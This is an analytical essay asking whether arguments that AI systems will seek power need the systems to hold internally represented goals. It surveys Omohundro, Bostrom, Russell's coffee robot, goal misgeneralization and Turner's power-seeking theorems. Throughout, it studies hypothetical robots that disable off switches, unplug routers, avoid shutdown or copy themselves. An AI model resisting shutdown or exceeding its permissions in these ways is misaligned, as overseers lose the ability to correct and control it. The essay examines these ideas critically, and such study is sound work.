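# Whether Instrumental Convergence Arguments Require Internally Represented Goals

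## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what is an internally represented goal?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as resources and continued operation, serve a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue those means. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. People with little in common tend to want money because it helps with most of what people want, and writers on AI safety apply the same reasoning to machines. A system built to play chess and a system built to find new drugs could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can do its job after someone has switched it off. The thesis is a main reason some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power. "Power-seeking" here means acting, with or without a motive, so as to reach states from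 which the system could still bring about many different outcomes.

The instrumental convergence argument is about agents with goals. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large numerical functions that a training process adjusts until their outputs score well, and no programmer writes a goal into them. A trained network might contain something that works as a goal, or it might consist of many learned reactions that together produce useful behaviour. Whether the argument still holds in the second case depends on which version of it is meant and on what "having a goal" means.

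### The thesis in Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, applies the idea to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by its own standard, and it acts to prevent this. It also gathers space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess.

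Omohundro's argument depends more on a system's internals than he suggested when he told his audience that he did not care whether it was made of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He allowed that designers might leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but expected the system to make it explicit later, provided that it could model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. His reason was economic. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, so a system able to inspect its own design has an incentive to remove such loops and write its preferences down as a utility function, which assigns a number to the desirability of each outcome. On this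 account, self-improvement produces a clearly represented goal. But the system needs something goal-like to begin with, since it has no reason to make changes unless it already judges them by their effects on some end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name and the standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. The argument for self-preservation is that an agent whose goal concerns the future can often make success more likely if it is still around then. It therefore has a reason to stay around,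 even if it places no value on its own survival.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it doesn't suit every convergent instrumental reason. Most adults have such a reason to file a tax return, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. He also limited the thesis: an agent may find that further resources aren't worth the effort if it lacks efficient technology for acquiring them, or if rivals have already taken them. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he expected the thesis to predict the behaviour of more intelligent agents better because they are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. This matters here because an agent that recognises its reasons and acts on them is already a planner of some sort.

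The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. This incentive follows from the task, so nobody has to program in a survival instinct.

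### From what would help to what agents do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims at the word "implying". The first, Goal Realization, is that several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values.

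Goal Realization is a claim about goals and the world they are set in. It could be true in a world without agents, since a full battery would help a robot fetch coffee even if nobody had ever built a robot. Goal Pursuit is a prediction about behaviour. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, we need to explain how the fact that something would help leads an agent to do it. The traditional explanation is that the agent has the goal, sees that the means would help, and takes the means for that reason. This step is easy to miss because many restatements of the thesis include only Goal Realization. Thorstad quotes three recent ones that say only that certain subgoals are "useful" for many final goals.

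Thorstad objects to the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit on the grounds that agents have many goals at once. Money would help him with most of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that a catastrophic version of the thesis, on which agents pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, needs an even stronger argument. Here Thorstad grants that the agent has goals and considers how they weigh against each other. He also mentions, but sets aside, the more basic problem that many arguments for the step assume artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. If a trained network has no goals, the traditional account of the step is unavailable, and Goal Pursuit loses its support unless another account replaces it.

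### Policies, rewards and optimal behaviour

The technical literature describes these ideas in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Its basic object is the Markov decision process. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the standard definition, which includes a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier history.) A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy is the rule, however implemented, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states it passes through and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later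 rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about where optimal policies tend to go, and they note that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

Russell put his coffee robot into this form in a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot's only reward comes from delivering coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the human. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the chance of being switched off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so pressing is optimal for every p above zero, provided it carries no penalty. The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that it would carry one, since humans retaliate. If pressing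 lowers the expected reward by c, it is optimal only when p is greater than c. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, said that designers would have to be very foolish to omit safeguards from the objective.

Both replies are about which objective people would write down and what would serve it. They mostly rest on the assumption that the finished machine would optimise that objective, though LeCun came close to raising the issue of whether it would when he said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. A Markov decision process determines which actions are optimal in it, but whether a robot trained in it presses the button depends on what the training produced.

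During training, reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. This does not ensure that the resulting policy pursues reward, or the thing the reward was meant to track.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent jumped and dodged as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training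 levels greatly reduced the problem.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, something other than what its designers intended, even though the training rewards were correct. The name suggests that the agent has the wrong goal, but it may not have a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor pursuing what the critic rated highly would have stopped there, but this one passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

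So the two halves of one system had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the half that controlled behaviour had learned something like "move right". A system can tend to move right while dodging obstacles without representing any outcome. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without any learned optimisation process inside the network, and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define a goal as any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, and state explicitly that the system need not contain a representation of it.

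### What would count as a goal inside the system

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines goals in terms of a policy's internal workings. Under this definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by "predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes", and those outcomes are its goals.

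Their clearest illustration is PlaNet, an agent with one learned component that estimates the present state of the world, another that predicts how actions will change it, and a third that predicts reward. At each step PlaNet searches for a plan by generating many possible sequences of actions, predicting where each would lead, adding up the predicted reward, and refining its plan accordingly. If the reward component has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

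Most networks have no such labelled parts, but Ngo and colleagues allow that a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They cite suggestive cases, such as a car-racing agent that learned to predict the effects of its actions although its training rewarded only driving. They leave open how far existing networks do this. They also consider a stricter definition, which requires the policy to decide using an internal reward, value or utility function over high-level outcomes, but do not adopt it because it is hard to specify precisely what would qualify.

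Even the looser definition combines representing a favoured outcome with predicting and comparing possible futures, which can occur separately. A thermostat's setting represents a favoured temperature and helps determine whether the heating comes on, but the thermostat doesn't predict or compare futures. The term "internally represented goal" is best kept for the broader notion of a representation, inside the system, of favoured or disfavoured outcomes that helps determine its actions. Search is a further property that a system may or may not have.

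### One robot, four ways of working

A hypothetical delivery robot works on one floor of an office building. Training rewards it only for each parcel it delivers during the day. Its battery lasts half a day, and the charging station is by the lift. A switch near the kitchen turns the robot off until the next morning, and staff press it when the robot gets in their way at lunch. The layout, timetable and staff habits never vary. By the end of training, the robot docks at noon, avoids the kitchen at lunchtime, and delivers nearly every parcel. Docking and avoiding the kitchen are both power-seeking in the behavioural sense, because a charged and running robot can still do many things that a stopped one cannot. At least four kinds of policy would produce exactly this behaviour.

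The simplest is a fixed response, in which the robot replays a memorised routine. It moves a set number of metres forward, turns left, drops the parcel, and stands by the lift from noon. Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to learn memorised action sequences when the training environment has too little variety.

A second possibility is a bundle of context-dependent heuristics. A heuristic is a learned tendency to respond in a certain way to certain features of a situation, without comparing outcomes. For example, the system approaches the charger's green light when its battery reading is low, and turns into the other corridor when there is a crowd near the kitchen. Each heuristic is active in its own context, and they share no single objective.

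A policy can also represent a goal without doing any search, in which case, like the thermostat, it never compares possible futures. A variable in the robot's network encodes the intended outcome, such as *parcel on desk 12* or *robot docked*, and the robot has learned to steer so that what its camera shows gets closer to that outcome. If an engineer changes the variable, the robot goes somewhere else.

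The last case is search over a represented objective. The robot generates possible plans for the day, predicts how each would go, counts the deliveries and chooses the plan with the most. In plans without charging, the robot stops in the early afternoon, and in plans that take it past the kitchen at lunchtime, it may get no further. The robot therefore chooses to charge and to avoid the kitchen at lunchtime, and would do so even if training had never rewarded either behavior.

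Now suppose the building manager moves the charger to the far end of the floor and gives the staff a phone app that turns the robot off over the office wireless network.

| Kind of policy | The charger has moved | The off command comes from an app |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Stands by the lift at noon and runs flat | No reaction |
| Heuristics | Docks if the green light comes into view, otherwise runs flat | No reaction; still avoids the kitchen |
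| Goal representation, no search | Goes to the old spot if the variable encodes a place, to the new one if it encodes the charger and the charger is in view | No reaction, unless its learned steering happens to cover the case |
| Search over an objective | Plans a route to the new charger once its model includes it | May stay out of wireless range or unplug the router, if its model links the app to lost deliveries |

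These are idealised types, and a real neural network may mix them. A large enough set of heuristics can also generalise further than described here, and a robot that uses search but has a poor model of wireless networks would do nothing about the app. Still, machines that were indistinguishable in training behave quite differently after two small changes to the building.

### Two predictions

People who say that AI systems will tend to seek power may be predicting either of two things. One is that trained systems will gather resources and avoid shutdown in situations like those of their training. This is true of all four robots. The training process connects usefulness to behaviour, because docking leads to more deliveries, deliveries bring reward, and reward strengthens docking. The robot need not understand any of this. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar process, observing that many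 real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them. They call the result a *goal* of acquiring resources, but the same reinforcement would equally well produce a habit.

The other prediction is that systems will seek power by new means in new situations. Omohundro made this prediction when he warned that the chess robot would break into other machines and copy itself. Bostrom thought we could foresee which instrumental values a superintelligence would pursue, but not its specific actions, since it might find methods no one had thought of. Ngo and colleagues suggest that misaligned systems would seek power more directly after training, possibly through novel strategies. The robot was never rewarded for unplugging a router, so something in its policy must connect that act with a favoured result. Search over a represented objective would make that connection,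 but it is disputed whether anything less would. Watching the robot dock by the lift for a year would not show which of the four machines it was, or whether it would ever unplug the router.

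## What do the theorems about optimal policies assume about an agent's insides?

The best-known formal results on instrumental convergence rest on a counting argument. Suppose a ghost stands just to the left of Pac-Man in the video game. Going left kills him, while going right lets him finish with either a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use this example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and assume for simplicity that death, the cherry and the apple are the only endings. They ignore the game's usual score and consider the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

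| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, because two of the three endings lie that way. Each value assignment that makes death the best ending has two variants that make survival best, one that swaps death's value with the cherry's and one that swaps it with the apple's.

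### Orbits and POWER

Turner and colleagues turned this kind of count into theorems about Markov decision processes in a paper whose conference version appeared in 2021. They hold the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its values among the states. The six rows above make up one orbit. A function with repeated values has a smaller orbit. For example, if one ending is worth 1 and the other two 0, its orbit has only three members.

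Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting within orbits. Most reward functions favour action a over action b if every orbit has at least as many members for which, of the two actions, only a is optimal as members for which only b is. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and ties count for neither side. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, which can represent someone's uncertainty about the agent's reward function.

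They also define a measure of power, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, V(R, s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects starting from state s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

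Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off receives the same reward r at every step, so V is r / (1 − γ) and the expression reduces to r. The POWER of being off is therefore the average of r, which is 1/2. If the robot can instead step into either of two permanent end states, it can choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. With three end states to choose from, POWER is 3/4. POWER is thus a property of a position in the environment, and an agent can move towards high-POWER states without computing or representing POWER.

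### Why symmetry favours open options

The main proof needs an environment in which one action offers everything that another offers, under different labels. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small world in which the agent can enter a room on the left or right but can't come back out. Each room has an entrance and two other spots, upper and lower, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. It can also stay for good in either spot in the right-hand room, but only in the lower one in the left-hand room.

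Take any reward function R that makes the left room better. Now swap the rewards of corresponding states in the two rooms, and call the result R′. Write Left(R) and Right(R) for the most reward the agent can collect in each room under R. Then:

Right(R′) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(R′)

The first step holds because the right room contains a copy of every route through the left room, and the swap moves the rewards along with the routes. The middle step is the assumption that left was better under R. The last step holds because every route through the left room under R′ corresponds to a route through the right room under R. So the swap turns each reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so no two functions are turned into the same one. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that make right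 better as make left better.

In some orbits, right is better than left for strictly more reward functions than the reverse. For example, if both upper spots are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, right is better because the agent can stay in the upper spot there. The swap leaves this function unchanged.

This argument works at every discount rate, but it requires an exact copy, with the same number of steps along each route, and few environments contain one. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a less demanding result about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average depends only on the rewards where it settles, which may be a single state or a loop. They model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to settle, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for any other state where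 the agent could stay forever makes somewhere else better. So most reward functions make it optimal to settle somewhere other than "off".

The same reasoning applies to any one place where a robot could stay, such as the centre of a room. Most reward functions make it suboptimal for the robot to stand there for ever, but it may still pass through. It can't pass through shutdown, because nothing comes afterwards, so an optimal policy that settles elsewhere must avoid shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by running into the ghost.

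### What the count leaves out

In the theorems, each member of an orbit counts once, regardless of how likely engineers are to write that reward function or how likely training is to produce a policy that suits it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner has also pointed out that people tend to build reward functions from a few features, and that shuffling may not preserve that structure. The office robot's reward, for example, depends only on whether a parcel has just arrived. Most shuffled versions would reward a set of unrelated situations that nobody would think of writing down.

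Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. An agent that values being off above all else will turn itself off, even if most permutations of its values would have kept it running. He considers a more charitable reading, on which a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent one of those permutations. But this is an empirical claim about how training goes wrong, and counting permutations doesn't support it.

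Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, which might stand for counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because we could no longer judge how attractive an option is by the number of states it leads to.

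### Seeking POWER can be a detour

POWER measures the ability to obtain reward, but this definition doesn't guarantee that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample. An agent that gives almost full weight to the future stands at a fork, and each state's reward is again an independent draw between 0 and 1. If it goes north, it can eventually settle in any of three places. If it goes north-east, it can settle in only two of those three. As in the calculation above, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of the reward functions, and north-east for the rest.

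Two times out of three, the best of the three places is one of the two shared ones, and going north is then a detour. POWER is an average, so it rises when an extra option is occasionally very valuable, but an action is optimal only if it comes out ahead, however narrowly. Turner and colleagues therefore need separate conditions for the two conclusions. They can draw both when two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other.

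### A lookup table would qualify

The theorems don't assume an internally represented goal, because their proofs don't refer to the inside of the agent. Whether a policy is optimal depends only on what it does in each state. For example, a table that lists a move for every possible position in Pac-Man is an optimal policy if those moves are optimal for some reward function. The theorems apply to this table just as they apply to a program that looks hundreds of moves ahead, even though the table doesn't represent a favoured outcome or compare possible futures.

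The informal explanations that accompany the theorems often make assumptions about an agent's insides. In his thesis, Turner illustrates instrumental convergence with Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose task is to prove a mathematical conjecture. The machine searches for plans that maximise its chance of success, so it takes resources that people wanted for other purposes. A machine that searches in this way represents its objective internally.

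The theorems do require optimality, which is very demanding. A policy has to act optimally in every state, including states that never came up in training. All four of the delivery robots described earlier did almost perfectly in training. But if the environment includes states in which the charger has moved, the robot that keeps waiting by the lift is not optimal, and the theorems don't apply to it. Turner says he can relax the requirement to near-optimality, but the allowed shortfall from optimal may be extremely small.

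A table can meet this standard only if it has a correct entry for every state, which is infeasible in an environment as rich as an office. To act optimally in situations it had never met, a system of feasible size would presumably have to work out what to do, most obviously by predicting and comparing outcomes. So although the theorems don't require search, their premise may be hard to satisfy in practice without it.

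They also need a reward function that describes what the policy pursues. Every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives all states the same reward, so knowing only that a policy is optimal for some reward function rules out no behaviour. To predict that a trained robot will avoid shutdown, we have to assume that it is optimal for the right kind of reward function, usually the one used in training. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions "reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". They add that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. A "goal" in this sense could still be a summary of behaviour, but it has to remain accurate in the situations we want to predict.

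*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the theorems assume an agent that maximises, or that training has shaped to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards for separate moments. Many ordinary aims don't have this form. Whether someone has kept a promise, for example, depends on what they said earlier, so a reward for keeping promises fits the model only if the present state includes a record of them.

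Writers on AI risk still cite the results as evidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses them to support the view that power-seeking is more than a hypothesis about future superintelligence, but it also cautions against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

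### Reward need not be what a policy is after

In 2022 Turner disputed the assumption that links his theorems to trained systems. He argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward, and that what a network comes to pursue depends on which of its computations the reward has strengthened.

His main example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Whenever it does so, a human presses a button that delivers reward. The training algorithm then strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". The AI hasn't been thinking about the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to pursue button presses. Even if it later understands that it could get more reward by pressing the button itself, nothing in its training has given it a reason to want reward.

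Turner argued that selecting for policies with high reward need not eventually produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the environment, training also selects for reaching red things. He noted that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that aim to maximise it. Langosco and colleagues' agents, which ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, are a clear example. We could not have predicted where they would go from any theorem about optimal policies for their reward function.

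This objection is about behaviour as much as internal workings. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward or performing any search. Turner claims that most trained agents will not behave this way, however they work inside.

He made the argument mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. He allowed that the answer might differ for systems that do much of their computation by searching while they run, and he accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would optimise reward. In 2025 he qualified the argument further, noting that a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and training before reinforcement learning begins,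 so it could have thoughts about reward early on, and training could strengthen them. He regards this as an empirical question.

### Is behaviour at the optimum still informative?

In an earlier online exchange, Turner had defended the study of optimal policies against Richard Ngo, who thought that safety researchers shouldn't reason about them at all. Turner argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so it is worth knowing how an agent would behave if it reached one. Turner also argued that anyone who expects a system to be safe during realistic training but unsafe at the optimum should have a strong explanation of why.

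Value iteration is an algorithm of this kind. It keeps a table of each state's estimated value and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the states that can follow. Once the estimates settle, the agent takes whichever action leads to the highest value.

Ngo answered that such proofs apply to methods that keep a separate table entry for each state, and that almost none of the non-trivial ones carry over to neural networks. He also thought an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. He compared it to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple settings. Turner, arguing against his own side, later noted that convergence proofs generally assume the agent keeps exploring, and that a real-world AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

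Turner also offered a more modest inference from the theorems. Even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent pursuing them keeps running, so a superintelligent agent with one of those goals could see it too. This inference may well be right, and it doesn't require the agent to be optimal. But it assumes that the agent has a goal and can work out what would serve it, neither of which the theorems assume.

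Turner has since written that Ngo was right and that not listening to him was a serious error. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he has added warnings to older posts that treated reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, and he and Tadepalli had already extended part of it to decision-makers that are not optimal. But he now thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions inside an agent that plans, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. On that interpretation, the argument needs an internally represented goal.

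## Do the theorems extend to policies that are not optimal?

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't need optimal policies. It still applies if Pac-Man doesn't always choose the best ending, as long as changing the values of the endings can redirect him from death to a piece of fruit. They call this property retargetability and prove that it is enough to create a tendency towards the larger set of outcomes.

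This matters for trained networks because the proof doesn't depend on how a policy works inside. A training process can be retargetable even if it only produces bundles of heuristics, provided a different reward would have produced different heuristics. But the argument then covers only outcomes that training can reach. To extend it to AI systems that seek power in the real world, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that such systems may have internally represented goals.

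### The theorem and its proof

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. In Pac-Man, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. Let θ be a setting that affects the decision, such as a utility function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome lies in A given θ. A setting favours A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ), and favours B if it is smaller. As before, the orbit of a setting is the set of all its shuffled versions.

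A decision rule is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For example, if Pac-Man always goes for the most valuable ending, swapping the values of death and the cherry turns every setting that favours death into one that favours the cherry.

A rule is n-fold retargetable if each orbit has n shuffles, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions:

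1. Each shuffle turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are among those the modeller allows.
3. Two different shuffles never turn settings that favour A into the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

If a rule is n-fold retargetable, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A (Theorem 3.6).

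The proof starts with an orbit in which k settings favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k distinct settings, because every shuffle can be undone, and by the first condition these all favour B. Applying φ₂ to the original k settings gives another k that favour B, and by the third condition none of them is in the first batch. Repeating this for all n shuffles gives n × k distinct settings in the same orbit, all favouring B. In the Pac-Man orbit, two settings favour death and there are two swaps, so at least four settings favour survival.

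The third condition prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli construct an example in which three settings favour death, and two swaps turn each of them into a setting that favours survival. Counting the six swaps would give a ratio of two to one for survival, but they produce only three distinct settings, each reached twice, so the orbit splits three to three.

It also follows that at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours B or is a tie. This answered a question left open by the earlier work on optimal policies, which had shown only that at least half of each orbit does so. If Pac-Man could reach a million different long-run outcomes by staying alive, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

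The second condition lets a modeller leave out reward functions that nobody would use. It also means the theorem wouldn't apply if designers were certain to give zero reward to any outcome that involved seizing power, because no allowed shuffle could then make such an outcome attractive. Turner considers it risky to rely on this exception, since much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing what a given objective will lead to.

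### Maximisers, satisficers and a stubborn rule

Many decision rules are retargetable. The table shows six of them, each applied to the same six ways of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple.

| Rule | How it picks an ending | Settings that favour survival | Ties | Settings that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | The most valuable | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimiser | The least valuable | 4 | 0 | 2 |
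| Boltzmann-rational | At random, with probability proportional to e to the power of the value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Random | At random, ignoring the values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A Boltzmann-rational chooser usually picks the better option but sometimes makes a mistake. If death is worth 5 and one of the fruits is worth 10, it dies about 0.7% of the time. A satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold. Whenever death meets the threshold, exactly one fruit does too, so the agent's chance of dying is at most 50%. The theorem holds for the satisficer because survival is more likely than death in two settings and less likely in none.

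Turner argues that extreme optimisation is only part of the problem. If most of the outcomes an AI could bring about require it to gain power first, then most of the good-enough outcomes may require this as well. This could apply even to a satisficer, such as an AI that only wants at least 100 paperclips, which might seem much less dangerous than one that wants as many as possible.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general theorem, which covers every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The options' names don't affect the choice, so if death and the cherry swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. The theorem therefore applies even to strange agents, such as one that picks only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1. It also applies to a quantiliser that ranks all its options and picks at random from, say, the top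 tenth.

This theorem requires B to contain n copies of A, not just more options than A. Turner gives a counterexample in which an agent can take a cherry for certain or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives an apple with probability 0.3 and a banana with probability 0.7, and the other reverses these odds. Two of the three fruits are worth 1 and the third is worth nothing. If the cherry is worth 1, a maximiser takes it, because the better gamble is worth only 0.7. This happens in two of the three possible assignments, even though there are two gambles and only one cherry.

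The stubborn rule isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. If it always picked the cherry instead, it would meet the definition trivially, because no setting would make it favour death. The random rule meets the definition for the same reason. "Retargetable" is therefore looser here than in ordinary English, because it includes some rules that nobody can redirect.

A rule can be retargetable without assigning a value to any outcome. Most of these rules do assign values, even though they don't require the agent to choose optimally. A minimiser and a satisficer both respond to a number attached to each outcome, so one might suspect that they still have a goal. However, the setting need not be a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The rule is retargetable because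 swapping 1 with any other number turns death into survival.

### Retargetable training can produce a rigid policy

For AI safety, the most important case is the one where θ is the reward function used in training. Then f(B | θ) is the probability that training with θ produces a policy whose behaviour leads to an outcome in B. Turner and Tadepalli stress that retargetability is in this case a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained policy.

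They prove that one simple learner meets the condition. It has five actions, each with a fixed reward, and 100 trials. On a fraction ε of the trials it tries an action at random, and on the rest it takes the action that has looked best so far. At the end it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% when ε is 0.2. So it nearly always learns the best action, and swapping that action's reward with the reward of any of the other four changes what it learns. This makes the training four-fold retargetable away from any single action.

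Like the stubborn rule, the finished policy takes the same action every time, and changing the reward afterwards does not redirect it. It doesn't represent an outcome or compare possible futures. The theorem still applies to the process that produced the policy, because a different reward would have produced a different policy.

The same is true of the office robot that runs on heuristics. Suppose its engineers can train it to deliver parcels, collect cups, water plants or switch itself off for the day, and that training always produces whichever result they reward most. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these results. In six of them, being off earns the most. In the other 18, the robot learns a job that takes all day, so it also learns to dock at noon and avoid the kitchen at lunchtime. Training could instil all of this as separate habits, with no internal variable that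 an engineer could change to give the robot another job. The robot would still have learned to keep itself running.

This does extend the earlier theorems, but the conclusion still holds only for most reward functions. *The Veto Variable* notes that covering more decision rules doesn't establish what any particular agent will do, only what agents tend to do. An engineer who chose one of the six remaining assignments would get a robot that turns itself off. As before, the count ignores how likely engineers are to choose each assignment. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to those that build on them.

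### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps. The player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. The only item in the first room is a key, which the player needs to get out.

Suppose the agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode, based on which items it is then holding. For example, each sword might be worth 5 and each key 2. We can shuffle the reward function by swapping the values between kinds of item, and then see whether the agent leaves the first room. Leaving counts as power-seeking because the agent can reach many more situations from outside the room.

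The result for an ideal planner, which always finds the best collection of items, is similar to the result for Pac-Man. The planner has a reason to stay only if the key is worth the most, and swapping the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least three times as many assignments of value favour leaving as favour staying.

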